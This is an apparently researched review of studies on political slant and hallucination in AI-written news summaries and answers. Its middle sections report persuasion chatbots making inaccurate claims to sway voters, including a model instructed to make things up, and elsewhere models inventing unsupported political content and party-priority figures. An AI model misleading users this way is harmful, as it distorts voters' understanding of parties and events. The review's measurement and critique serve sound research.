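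Lee and colleagues concluded that hallucinated text can be politically biased as well as inaccurate or unverifiable. They said that, as far as they knew, nobody had discussed this before. They mostly call this bias "hallucinatory framing bias", but they also use "political hallucination" near the end of the paper.

### Does hallucination explain the bias?

The invented tweets show that political hallucination happens. Lee and colleagues also suggest, more cautiously, that hallucination is a major reason for the multi-document models' high bias scores, but the evidence for this is much weaker.

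The correlation between bias and faithfulness is about −0.90 across all six summarisers, but about 0.20 without BART-Multi and Pegasus-Multi, so the negative correlation depends on those two models. Both were trained on the same collection of news, so they may share other faults that raise the bias score.

One such fault is that the bias score depends on length. It adds up arousal ratings without dividing by the number of words, so a longer summary tends to score higher. The paper doesn't report the summaries' lengths, but its word-overlap figures allow a rough estimate. These figures include recall (the share of the neutral summary's words that appear in the model's summary) and a combined score that can be used to calculate precision (the share of the model's words that appear in the neutral summary). Dividing recall by precision gives the length of the model's summary relative to the neutral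 one.

By this estimate, BART-Multi's summaries were 2.1 times as long as the neutral ones and Pegasus-Multi's 2.0 times, compared with 1.1 times for BART-CNN. Dividing the bias scores by these ratios gives about 4.1 for BART-Multi, 3.8 for Pegasus-Multi and 3.0 for BART-CNN. BART-Multi's score falls from 2.6 times BART-CNN's to about 1.4 times. LexRank, which only copies text and so can't invent any, scores 3.6, almost the same as Pegasus-Multi. Length may therefore explain most of the difference that seemed to come from hallucination, although invented sentences can themselves make a summary longer.

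The faithfulness score, FeQA, is also imperfect. LexRank copies its sentences word for word but scores only 53%, so this doesn't mean that 47% of the content is invented. FeQA may partly penalise rewording. This could explain why NeuS-Title, which paraphrases more than NeuS-FT, scores 12 points lower on faithfulness although it has the least bias of all.

Two summaries of the same event show that slant and hallucination can occur separately. House Democrats had asked 81 people and organisations connected with Trump for documents. NeuS-FT copied a faithful but heavily slanted sentence from the right-leaning article, which called the earlier Russia investigation "a waste of time and taxpayer money". NeuS-Title wrote a neutral account containing a hallucination with no obvious slant. It attributed the request to the House intelligence committee instead of the judiciary committee, as in the source.

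A better test would compare the bias scores of the supported and unsupported sentences in each summary. Lee and colleagues didn't report such a test or count how many summaries contained invented political content, so their examples don't show how common it was.

### Four ways to slant the Mill Lane report

Political hallucinations don't have to be false. Suppose the town's records show that the council held two public meetings about closing the Mill Lane library, and that it approved £60,000 for new office furniture on the night of the vote. The newspaper report mentions neither. A model could turn readers against the closure in any of these ways:

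| Sentence in the summary | Kind of addition |
|---|---|
| The council did not consult residents. | A false claim |
| The council approved £60,000 for new office furniture on the same night. | A true claim that the report doesn't support |
| Reyes has never cared about people who can't afford books. | A claim nobody can check |
| The council voted 7 to 4 to axe the library. | A loaded word |

In the earlier grid of support and truth, the first three belong in the row for claims that the report neither supports nor contradicts. Only the sentence about consulting residents would fail a fact-check. The sentence about furniture may sway readers more, because Reyes can't deny it. Some readers would say it belongs in the story, and a journalist might well have included it. But when a model adds it to a summary, readers will probably attribute that editorial decision to the newspaper.

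The bias score would probably miss both of these sentences, since "consult", "residents" and "furniture" are not very emotional words. It is better at catching a word like "axe", which a faithfulness checker would probably accept because the report says that the council voted to close the library. Someone looking for political hallucinations would need both checks, and could still miss a calmly worded claim if the faithfulness checker made a mistake.

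### Is a loaded word a hallucination?

There is a good argument that "axe" introduces framing bias but isn't a hallucination. Maynez and colleagues counted a paraphrase as supported, and "axe" and "close" describe the same event. No fact about the town would make one true and the other false.

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023) argue in *P^3SUM* that a faithful summary should preserve the author's perspective as well as the facts. A reader who sees "axe" in a summary will think the newspaper disapproves of the closure, though nothing in the report supports that. But if tone counts as content, removing it is also unfaithful. A calm summary of a furious editorial would misrepresent the editorial, although Lee and colleagues wanted their models to write such summaries.

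Many loaded words also make a claim. "Gunman" implies that the person fired a gun, while "suspect" implies only that the police think so. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) lists labels such as "the respected analyst" and "the partisan blogger" among the ways a text can favour one source over another. A checker can at least look for anything in the source that supports calling the analyst respected. The "fake news" example is also a claim, because the summary put the words in quotation marks and attributed them to Trump, although Lee and colleagues describe it partly as a matter of style.

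A practical test is to replace the loaded word with a plain one and ask whether the new sentence could be true while the old one was false. If so, the loaded word adds a claim, and the usual definition of hallucination covers it. If not, as with "axe", it seems clearer to call the problem added framing bias. If both counted as hallucination, the hallucination rate would combine invented quotations with ordinary choices between synonyms, and readers couldn't tell how much of each it included.

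### Comparing a summary with its source

The bias score compares a generated summary with a neutral one, which most news stories don't have. Lee and colleagues therefore propose using the source instead. The program would remove every word in the generated summary that also appears in the source, then score the emotional words that remain. A high score could be a sign of political hallucination.

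This version matches the definition better than the original. NeuS-FT repeated the outlet's slant when it copied the phrase about a waste of taxpayer money, but it didn't add any. The original score penalises that phrase, but the new one wouldn't. It would still penalise "axe" because the Mill Lane report doesn't use the word.

But the method could make mistakes. If an article says that a man was "murdered" and the summary says he was "killed", the method would count "killed" as an addition, although it is milder. A long article contains many emotional words, and a model could use them to invent a quotation without being penalized. The method would also miss slant by omission. Lee and colleagues suggested it for future work and didn't test it.

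Liu, Feng and colleagues used a program that labels a text left, centre or right to compare 500 articles with their summaries from six models, including ChatGPT. The label changed in more than half of the summaries. They proposed a summariser that checks its draft against the article's label at every step and corrects any shift away from it. It kept the original label about 55% of the time, better than most alternatives but still not very good.

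However, the labels also changed for 57% to 61% of the human-written summaries in two standard collections. In the BBC collection, the label changed from left to right for 38% of the summaries. Each of these summaries is the opening sentence of its article, so it is unlikely that the two have opposite slants that often. The program is probably unreliable on such short texts, in which case some of the changes in the models' summaries are errors too.

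### Training a model to write neutrally

Three of the *NeuS* researchers later tried to reduce framing bias by changing how a model trains. Bang, Lee and Fung (2023), in *Mitigating Framing Bias with Polarity Minimization Loss*, gave BART an extra exercise. As well as learning to write AllSides' neutral summary, the model had to predict a right-leaning article from a left-leaning one about the same event, and the other way round. The total training penalty was

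$$L=L_{\text{summary}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{polar}}$$

where *L*_summary is the penalty for predicting the neutral summary badly, *L*_polar is the penalty for predicting the opposing article badly, and *λ* sets how much the second exercise counts. The hope was that a model that practised both directions would learn to concentrate on what the two articles had in common.

The best version was trained on pairs of articles that differed most in wording, which Bang and colleagues took as a sign that they covered different information. It reduced the bias score from NeuS-Title's 2.53 to 1.78, a 30% reduction, although the paper's text gives it as 7%. Training in only one direction was much less effective, with scores of 2.33 and 2.47, because the model then tended to imitate one side.

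People compared 30 pairs of summaries and found the new model's summary less biased in 16, equally biased in 7 and more biased in 7. In one pair, both summaries mentioned that Trump would speak at a conservative conference, but only the older model's added that he was expected to attack President Biden's immigration policies.

The 30% reduction is a best case, because Bang and colleagues tried four values of *λ* and reported the one with the lowest score. With the other three, the reduction was between 6% and 16%. Longer summaries still tend to get higher (worse) scores, so a model can improve its score by writing less.

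Some of the examples suggest that the new model avoided slant by leaving out information. In June 2020 officers used tear gas on protesters before Trump visited a church near the White House. The left-leaning and centre headlines mentioned the tear gas, and AllSides' neutral headline mentioned the "dispersal of protesters". The new model wrote "Trump Visits Church Burned in George Floyd Protests". Bang and colleagues present this as a success because it uses "protests" instead of "riots", but it omits the dispersal, which was the subject of the controversy. For a set of articles about whether Democrats would win the 2018 midterms, the model produced "Midterm elections in the U.S. Election", which is neutral only because it contains almost no information.

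The study doesn't report a faithfulness score, so it can't show whether the model invented less political content or just wrote in a calmer tone. Bang and colleagues warn that their model could hallucinate and recommend showing readers the sources. *Tracing Partisan Bias to Its Emotional Fingerprints* (2025) continued this line of work with a model called NeutraSum, which had the lowest scores for emotional language among the models compared. These scores, too, are only indirect evidence of how much the model invented.

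### How often summaries are framed

Later studies tested more models and used language models instead of word lists to judge the output. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) examined 15,499 summaries of BBC articles, produced by 27 summarisers ranging from early systems such as GPT-2 to GPT-4 and Claude. Three OpenAI models voted on whether each summary was "framed", meaning that its emphasis, omissions, wording or assignment of blame favoured a particular interpretation.

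In one example, the BBC summarized its article by saying that a study had found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat in South African burgers and sausages. A model wrote that the country had been "hit by a growing scandal" over meat products. Pastorino and Moosavi point out that both summaries can fit the facts, but a strict checker would still check whether the article supported the claim that the scandal was "growing".

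An expert also labelled 320 of the summaries. Of those that the models had called framed, the expert agreed on 77.8%, and the expert considered 16.3% of the others framed too. Pastorino and Moosavi used these figures to correct the results. If the models flag a share *q* of a system's summaries, its corrected framing rate is

$$0.778\,q+0.163\,(1-q)$$

The rate therefore stays between 16.3% and 77.8%, whatever a system writes. The correction also assumes that the judges make the same mistakes about every system, which may not be true when some systems write much better than others.

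By this measure, about 53% of the BBC's summaries of political news were framed, and nearly all the more capable models had higher rates. For health and science the BBC's figure was 31%, and many of the larger models exceeded that too. Smaller models often had lower rates, but Pastorino and Moosavi note that a badly written summary may be too incoherent to contain any framing. Size doesn't seem to be the main cause, because within a single family of models the larger versions tended to have slightly lower rates. Models trained on the BBC summaries also had lower rates than the versions that weren't.

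The judges labelled each summary as framed or not without establishing where the framing came from. A faithful summary of a framed article would therefore count as framed, so these figures are not rates of political hallucination. The comparison with the BBC is still informative because the journalists and the models summarised the same articles. It suggests that the models used a more interpretive style, but not that they invented anything.

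In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) compared model-written summaries with their sources. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo and three small models with downloadable weights summarise 1,000 news interviews from CNN and the American broadcaster NPR, and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. GPT-4o-mini labelled every source and summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the researchers counted a change of framing when a summary's label differed from its source's.

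| Summariser | Framing changes, news interviews | Framing changes, product reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 24.8% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion weights) | 22.1% | 14.9% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion weights) | 21.9% | 14.5% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 26.2% | 34.5% |

The paper's main figure, 21.86%, is the average of eight percentages, half of which are for reviews of products such as tablets. The average for news alone is about 24%. The most common change in news was from negative to neutral, in 9% to 13% of the summaries, followed by neutral to negative, in 7% to 9%. Complete reversals were very rare.

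Some of these changes are probably labelling errors. Alessa and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini was right 92% of the time on Amazon reviews, but they didn't test it on news. If it were equally accurate on news, and its mistakes about a source and its summary were unrelated, it would wrongly report a change in about 15% of the cases where there was none. The mistakes are probably related, which would lower that figure, but a measured rate of 22% to 26% could still be well above the true one. A change of sentiment also isn't necessarily political, since a summary that leaves out a guest's complaints about the weather could count as a change of framing.

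Alessa and colleagues also tried to prevent the changes. One method made negative words less likely as the model wrote. With the larger Llama model, this reduced the changes from 14.5% to 13.6% in product reviews but increased them from 21.9% to 24.9% in news interviews. That makes sense if the news was bad, because a summary that avoided negative words would then be less like its source.

Newer systems seem to add slant less often than they remove it. Xia and colleagues studied AI browsers using summaries from early 2026 and found that about 31% of slanted articles got a more neutral summary. Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Left, Right, or Center?*, that nine recent models tended towards centrist framing. Of the 8,381 articles that Xia and colleagues classed as neutral, 94.7% got neutral summaries, so about 5% gained some slant. Their summary of the findings gives 2.6%,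 apparently because it averages the shifts to the left and to the right instead of adding them. Even 5% may be too high, since the model that labelled the texts agreed with a human annotator only 80% of the time.

Xia and colleagues also estimate that less than 1% of all sentences in the summaries were made up, meaning the article neither stated nor implied them. But they measured slant for whole summaries and support for individual sentences, so their results don't show how many of the made-up sentences were political. *Directional Hallucinations* (2026) comes closer to measuring this, because it identifies unsupported sentences in answers about news and examines whether they lean to one side.

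## Does invented political content lean to one side?

*Directional Hallucinations* reports that about two thirds of the unsupported sentences in four models' answers about American news articles leaned left, and that most leaned left even when the article came from a right-leaning outlet. But the researchers didn't run their left-or-right classifier on supported sentences for comparison, so the lean could come from the classifier instead of the models.

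### Four models and 21,727 news articles

The researchers, at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, used articles that AllSides had featured between 2012 and 2022. Of the 21,727 articles, 10,261 were labelled left, 7,214 right and 4,252 centre. Llama 3 8B wrote one neutral question about the main point of each article. It and three other models then answered the question, with instructions to use only the article. The answers averaged between one and two sentences.

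ANAH-v2, the labelling program from Gu and colleagues, compared each sentence with the article. Sentences that contradicted the article or could not be verified against it counted as hallucinated. A second program then classified the hallucinated sentences as left or right, leaving out those about centre articles.

| Model | Share of sentences hallucinated | Hallucinated sentences classed as left | The same, for right-leaning articles only |
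|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 21.3% | 69.8% | 65.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 14.2% | 67.0% | 62.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.1% | 64.2% | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.8% | 66.9% | 61.9% |
| All four | – | 67.5% | 63.2% |

The models hallucinated at very different rates, but their hallucinated sentences leaned in the same direction. An article's political leaning made little difference to the rate. DeepSeek's hallucination rates were 22.5% for left-leaning articles and 20.7% for right-leaning ones, while GPT-4o mini's were 7.9% and 7.8%. The models hallucinated most on contested subjects such as presidential elections, healthcare, immigration and gun control.

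To test whether the models were guessing, the study also measured the entropy of each next-token prediction. The formula is the same as for semantic entropy but uses possible next tokens instead of groups of answers, so a model split evenly between two tokens has an entropy of about 0.69. In the three models with downloadable weights, entropy averaged 0.64 in hallucinated sentences and 0.32 in supported ones. Each extra unit of entropy multiplied the odds of a hallucination by 40, so the 0.32 gap between those averages corresponds to a rough tripling of the odds. This result doesn't depend on the political classifier, and it fits the argument by Kalai and colleagues that models guess when they lack knowledge.

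Uncertainty explains the lean less well. Hallucinated sentences with higher entropy were more likely to be labeled left for DeepSeek and, to a lesser extent, Llama, but not for Mistral. Uncertainty may therefore explain why a model invents content without explaining the content's political lean.

### What the classifier does with a neutral sentence

The researchers trained the classifier on equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning articles. It correctly labelled 74% of the 1,446 test articles, and its F1 score, which accounts for both missed and mistaken labels, was also 0.74. A version with a third option, "centre", scored only 0.62, so they dropped that option and the classifier had to label every sentence as left or right.

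Many sentences, such as "The library will close in March", have no political lean, but this classifier has to label every sentence left or right. The study tests the left share against 50%, which is a fair benchmark only if the classifier splits neutral sentences evenly. It may not, because it was trained on headlines and the openings of articles, which contain far more clues than a single sentence. It may also have learned which subjects left-leaning outlets cover most, in which case it could label a neutral sentence about healthcare as left.

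Even if 80% of the hallucinated sentences had no political lean and the rest were split evenly between left and right, the classifier could produce the reported 67.5% by labeling about 71% of the neutral sentences as left-leaning.

The study's figures suggest that something like this may have happened. When given whole articles, the classifier labeled 77% of the left-leaning ones and 30% of the right-leaning ones as left, a gap of 47 percentage points. For hallucinated sentences, the published figures imply about 70% for left-leaning articles and 63% for right-leaning ones, a gap of only 7 points. Either the slant of the models' inventions has almost nothing to do with the slant of the article, or the classifier can hardly distinguish left from right in a single sentence and mostly gives its default label.

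Among other replies, the researchers point out that the classifier chose "left" for 53.4% of the test articles, which is too slight a tilt to explain shares of 64% to 70%. But its tilt on isolated sentences could be quite different.

They also argue, correctly, that random errors would pull the result towards 50% and hide a real lean. If the classifier were as accurate on sentences as on articles, correcting for random errors would raise the left share from 67.5% to about 80%. But the errors aren't random if the classifier tends to choose "left" when a sentence gives it little information, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't fully rule out different accuracy on the two sides.

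The third argument is that four independently developed models show the same pattern, which suggests a common cause, probably English-language training text. But the same classifier judged all four models, so bias in the classifier could also explain the pattern.

They have a better answer to the worry that Llama's questions pushed the answers to the left. If that were so, Llama itself should have leaned furthest left, but it leaned the least. They also argue that any articles the models had seen in training should have reduced hallucinations without making them lean left or right.

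The paper doesn't report what share of the supported sentences the classifier labels left, and the claim depends on that figure. The models wrote roughly 98,000 supported sentences, so classifying them would take little compute. If the classifier labeled 63% of the supported sentences from right-leaning articles left, the same share as for the invented sentences, there would be no drift. If it labeled only 35% of them left, invention would add 28 points, which would be an important finding.

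ANAH-v2 can also mistake accurate statements for hallucinations, and nobody had validated it specifically on American political news. All four models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so even a real lean in their answers might not appear in current systems.

### Errors made on behalf of a candidate

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, found a lean that seems to go the other way. Before the 2024 American election, a chatbot tried to persuade more than 2,300 people to support either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, exchanging three rounds of messages with each person (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). The researchers instructed the chatbot to be respectful and rely on facts. A Perplexity model with web search scored the accuracy of its messages from 0 to 100, and the pro-Trump messages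 scored 22.5 points lower on average than the pro-Harris ones.

The gap narrowed during the conversation. Lin and colleagues' regression implies that it was about 35 points in the first message and 9 in the fourth, mostly because the pro-Trump messages improved. They also had 12 other models reply to 400 participants' opening messages, and the pro-Trump replies scored about 49 points lower.

The gap was much smaller elsewhere. In Canada's 2025 election, messages for the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, scored 1 to 3 points lower than those for the Liberal Mark Carney, depending on the model. In Poland, the gap between the right-wing Karol Nawrocki and Rafał Trzaskowski was about 6 points. Scores for arguments for and against a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs did not differ significantly.

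The scores measure factual error rather than lack of support from a source, because these chatbots weren't summarising an article. The lean also differs, since a false claim in a pro-Trump message presumably helps the right, whereas the unsupported sentences in *Directional Hallucinations* supposedly help the left. That paper reconciles the two findings by suggesting that a model with a latent leftward tendency makes more mistakes when arguing for the right because it has to work against that tendency. This is possible, but neither study tests it.

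The accuracy scores also depend on more than facts. Perplexity gave 25 to a paragraph that credited Trump's policies with economic growth, partly because the paragraph ignored trends from the Obama years. It gave 20 to a prediction that Trump's approach could help businesses develop cleaner technology. A paragraph that called Harris a compelling choice for people who want honest leadership got 100, but another that praised her integrity got 0. The clearest factual error among the published examples was a claim that Harris supported Medicare for All, which she had since dropped. It got 25, the same as the paragraph about economic growth. These examples show that the scoring penalised some omissions and opinions as heavily as false statements, but they are too few to show that it favoured one side.

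Lin and colleagues checked the scoring for bias. Perplexity's ratings of 207 news articles correlated at 0.79 with the average ratings of three professional fact-checkers, whose ratings correlated at only 0.62 with each other. The researchers also showed 80 of the verdicts to 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans, and the average rater agreed with every one. This is decent evidence against a large bias, but news articles differ from persuasive paragraphs, and the raters saw each verdict before saying whether they agreed with it.

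Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran a much larger experiment on issues instead of candidates. In it, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 issues, chosen to balance left and right. A model with web search checked 466,769 of the chatbots' claims and rated 81% of them accurate.

Accuracy depended heavily on how the chatbot argued. Telling chatbots to use facts and evidence made them more persuasive, shifting opinions by 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to persuade. But for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with that instruction and 78% with others. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The false claims may not be why people were persuaded, since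 a large Llama model told to make things up made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

The main results don't compare the accuracy of left-wing and right-wing arguments, so they can't confirm or contradict the American gap. But they suggest that if the pro-Trump chatbot put more checkable claims in its messages, it might have made more errors for that reason alone. Because the list of issues is balanced, splitting the results by political direction would also be a good test of whether the gap extends beyond particular candidates.

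### Left, right or centre, depending on the judge

Kennedy and colleagues had nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, summarise 1,000 articles divided evenly between left, centre and right. Gemini 3 Pro labelled each summary's political leaning. When the models were told to be faithful, Gemini's label matched the article's only about 40% of the time, and most of the mismatched summaries were labelled centre.

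Kennedy and colleagues take this as evidence that the models drift to the centre, and they connect the drift with safety training, but they didn't compare the same model with and without that training. In another part of the study, Gemini also labelled many original left-leaning and right-leaning articles as centre, so it could label a summary as centre even if the summary fully preserved the article's slant.

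Their test of deliberately slanted summaries is just as hard to interpret. Gemini recognised the slant in about 85% of Claude's left-leaning summaries but only 61% of its right-leaning ones. For Grok's summaries, the figures were 95% and 83%. Either Claude and Grok are worse at writing right-leaning summaries or Gemini is worse at recognising them.

Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, used a different classifier and found that most models leaned right. They gave 13 models sets of articles from left, centre and right outlets and measured the leaning of the combined summaries. Between 4% and 22% of the content was centrist, where they expected a third. The result for Llama 3 8B was 54% right and 39% left, whereas a model of the same family and size measured 64% left in *Directional Hallucinations*.

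| Study | Text judged | Judge | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Directional Hallucinations* | Unsupported sentences | Classifier with two labels | Left |
| Huang and colleagues | Whole summaries of several articles | Classifier with three labels | Mostly right, little centre |
| Kennedy and colleagues | Whole summaries of one article | Gemini 3 Pro | Centre |
| Xia and colleagues | Articles and their summaries | GPT-5.2 | Summaries more neutral than articles |

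These results probably differ because the judges have different defaults, though they could all be true, since a model might write right-leaning summaries and still invent left-leaning details. The study by Xia and colleagues is the most informative about whether summarizing changes an article's slant. The same judge rated each article and its summary, so a constant bias in the judge should largely cancel out.

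The study found that the browsers toned down 33% of right-leaning articles and 28% of left-leaning ones. Most of the difference came from Microsoft Edge, which toned down 53% of right-leaning articles and 34% of left-leaning ones, while Chrome and Comet toned down the two sides about equally. All three browsers softened favourable coverage of Republicans more often than hostile coverage, with average rates of 41% and 23%. For Democrats the rates were almost equal, at 35% for favourable coverage and 33% for hostile coverage.

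The browsers removed praise of Republicans more often than criticism of them, which could make the news as a whole less favourable to Republicans. But Xia and colleagues suggest that the pattern may reflect how the original articles express their views. For example, a summary may keep criticism that consists of reported events but drop praise that consists of adjectives. The slant is in what the browsers removed, and it isn't evidence that they invented anything.

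### Where a lean could come from

*Directional Hallucinations* favours training text as the explanation. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, examined samples of the text used to train three open models. Most documents had no clear political lean, but among those that did, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.7 and 6.3 to 1, depending on the dataset. A count of news outlets in three of the pretraining datasets, made without a classifier, also showed more text from the left.

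Ceron and colleagues then compared the views in the pretraining text with the models' answers to 239 statements from European voting guides. Across eight policy issues, the average correlation was 0.88. This is weaker evidence than it appears because each correlation rests on only eight points. The views in the different pretraining datasets were also very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, so a model's answers would probably match another model's training text almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues say that the result doesn't establish a cause.

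Post-training could add to the lean or create a different one. In OLMo 3, the only one of these models with training data available for every stage, the post-training data were more lopsided than the pretraining data. But the model's answers already leaned the same way after pretraining, which suggests that the lean began before post-training.

Developers can evidently change how a model handles politics. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* describes a Washington Post test of six leading models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave the most slanted answers, and even Grok, which its developer presents as an alternative to "woke" AI, leaned left more often than not. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of cases. Large developers train on much of the same public web text, so such a large difference probably comes from later training or the instructions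 developers give their models.

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in how models discussed contentious topics. The evidence that many models express left-leaning opinions is therefore fairly good. But a model could express left-leaning opinions and still invent mostly neutral details, such as dates and job titles, when it summarises the news.

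Much of the apparent lean in invented sentences could come from the measuring tools, given the missing comparison and the contradictory results from different judges. The tools are less likely to account for the whole American gap in Lin and colleagues, where the scoring passed two reasonable checks.

That gap could partly reflect real differences between the claims the chatbots had to defend. If one candidate's case relies more on claims that fact-checkers reject, a chatbot arguing for that candidate will tend to repeat them, even if it has no political slant of its own. The large variation between countries fits this explanation better than a uniform bias against the right, though not decisively, because the experiments also used different models and instructions. Vargiu and Nai prefer a different but compatible explanation, that persuasion exploits imbalances in what the models "know".

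### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could start with fictional news, so that differences between real politicians' records can't affect the results. They would write many stories like the Mill Lane report, each in two versions that differ only in whether Councillor Reyes is a Democrat or a Republican. A model would summarise both versions, and people would identify the unsupported sentences in the summaries.

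Raters from both parties would then judge whether each of these sentences was favourable to Reyes, unfavourable or neither, with the party's name blacked out. They couldn't favour a party they couldn't see, and they wouldn't have to force a closing date into a political category. The result would be the difference

$$\Delta=P(\text{unfavourable}\mid\text{Republican})-P(\text{unfavourable}\mid\text{Democrat})$$

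where each probability is a share of the unsupported sentences. If Δ is above zero, the model's inventions are harder on Republicans.

The researchers would repeat the test on an open model after each stage of training, and on copies of the model trained with a different mix of political text. They would also run the classifier from *Directional Hallucinations* on the same sentences, and add matched stories about real politicians. The explanations predict different results:

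| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Measuring tools | The classifier finds a lean, but the raters don't |
| Real differences between claims | The raters find a lean for real politicians, but not for fictional ones |
| Training text | The lean is there after pretraining and changes with the mix of text |
| Post-training | The lean appears or grows only after post-training |

More than one of these could be true. The early stages would be awkward to test because a model that has only been pretrained doesn't follow instructions well, so the researchers might have to present the task as a text to continue.

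A test of moderate size would be enough. Suppose 35% of the unsupported sentences are unfavourable in one version and 25% in the other. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 330 unsupported sentences per version. If summaries have three sentences and 5% of sentences are unsupported, each model would need to summarise both versions of about 2,200 stories.

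## How accurate are models about parties, elections and news?

People ask chatbots what a party wants, how to vote and what happened this week, and an invented answer can mislead them whichever side it favours. Models do much better on these questions when they are given clear evidence. Published failure rates range from 0% to 90%, largely because testers ask different questions and count different faults.

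### Party positions from memory

Attia and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, asked seven models about eight parties in Japan and South Korea, without giving them documents or a search engine. The correct answers came from the Manifesto Project, whose trained coders split each party's manifesto into short statements and assign each one to a policy category. The share of statements in a category measures how much a party wrote about an issue, regardless of its position on that issue.

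Attia and Chudziak grouped these shares into four levels of emphasis: under 1%, 1% to 5%, 5% to 10%, and 10% or more. For each issue, they asked the model either to place one party on this scale or to compare the country's four parties and name those that stressed the issue most and least.

| Task | Models | Best fixed guess |
|---|---|---|
| Name the party that stresses the issue most | 58.1% | 22.2% |
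| Name the party that stresses it least | 48.3% | 27.8% |
| Place one party at the right level | 22.4% | 37.9% |
| Place one party within one level | 58.8% | 80.7% |

Someone who knew nothing about the parties and always answered "not a stated priority" would have placed them more accurately than the models did.

Attia and Chudziak suggest that models learn how parties rank on an issue because people write about the ranking. Journalists often say that one party cares more about welfare than its rivals, but hardly ever say what share of its manifesto deals with welfare. A model that has learned only the ranking has no share to report, so it makes up a figure.

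The invented levels are usually too high. The models rated an issue a moderate or core priority 72.2% of the time, but by the coders' figures it was one only 33.7% of the time. Answers that were off by two or more levels matched a rival party's true level no more often than chance would predict, so these errors don't seem to come from mixing up parties. The models exaggerated fairly evenly, which preserved much of the parties' order. In 36 cases where a model placed one party above all the others, that party was the right one 52.8% of the time.

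When Attia and Chudziak repeated the questions with the coded levels of all four parties in the prompt, correct placements rose to 95.6%. The models can therefore use the scale, though this test was easy because the prompt contained the answer.

The models may hold roughly accurate information about the level but express it badly, as Attia and Chudziak acknowledge. The question offered labels such as "a core priority" and "a minor mention". A reasonable person might call an issue that fills 6% of a manifesto a core priority, but the scoring treats it as moderate. The "Economic Goals" category caused this kind of problem. Coders use it only for general statements that fit nowhere else, so a party with a detailed economic programme scores low. The models rated the category a top priority with high confidence, and Attia and Chudziak left it out of the main results. The wording could also explain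 some of the apparent exaggeration in the other nine categories.

### Which models declined

Every model was instructed to say if it wasn't confident about a party's platform, and could answer "unknown". The models differed far more in how often they answered "unknown" than in how many placements they got right. The last column below is calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Right | One level off | Further off | Declined | Right, as a share of attempts |
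|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26% | 44% | 25% | 4% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25% | 31% | 44% | 0% | 25% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 25% | 39% | 24% | 13% | 29% |
| Cohere Command-A | 22% | 32% | 31% | 15% | 26% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 21% | 35% | 38% | 6% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet | 21% | 22% | 3% | 54% | 45% |
| Mistral Large | 17% | 50% | 32% | 1% | 17% |

Claude Sonnet ranks second to last by number of right answers, but it declined more than half of the questions. When it answered, it was right 45% of the time and almost never far off, though it gave only 33 answers and those questions may have been easier. Gemini never declined, and 44% of its answers were wrong by at least two levels.

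The overall result is still poor when refusals are excluded. The seven models together were then correct about 26% of the time, well below the fixed guess.

Models also check claims poorly when they rely on what they learned in training. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports F1 scores of about 0.1 to 0.3 for models working this way. Extra reasoning raised F1 by an average of 0.06. Web search helped more, but not consistently.

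### Party positions with evidence

*Polistemics* (Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues, 2026) tested how models answer political questions when the evidence they are given is damaged in controlled ways. The evidence came from two popular voting guides for the 2025 national elections, Germany's Wahl-O-Mat and the Netherlands' StemWijzer, which record whether each party agrees with a policy statement and why. A language model rewrote the reasons as passages of four to six sentences. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Flash then answered questions such as what the CDU/CSU, Germany's main conservative group, thinks about continued military support for Ukraine.

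Peters and colleagues judged the answers by three standards:

- Faithfulness means representing the supplied evidence accurately, without inventing, distorting or omitting anything.
- Impartiality means reporting the position without praising it, criticising it, adding loaded language or toning it down.
- Epistemic calibration means sounding as certain as the evidence allows, and telling the reader when it doesn't settle the question.

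Three other language models answered yes-or-no questions about each response, such as whether it added unsupported claims, and the majority answer counted. The score for a standard is the share of these checks that the responses passed. The overall score is the average of the three standards' scores.

| Evidence | What the model received | Score for Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A passage with the party's position and reasons | 97% |
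| Noisy | The same passage among four similar but irrelevant ones | Within a point of 97% |
| Counterfactual | The position of the party's most distant opponent instead of its own | Within a point of 97% |
| Absent | No relevant passage | 86% |
| Vague | A rewritten passage that never takes a side | 85% |
| Contradictory | The passage and a conflicting one from an opposing party | 80% |

The 80% score for contradictory evidence is an average across three standards, so it doesn't mean that a fifth of the answers were wrong. It also overstates how well the models handled contradictions, because impartiality scores averaged about 98% overall. If impartiality stayed at that level when the evidence was contradictory, the other two standards averaged only about 71%.

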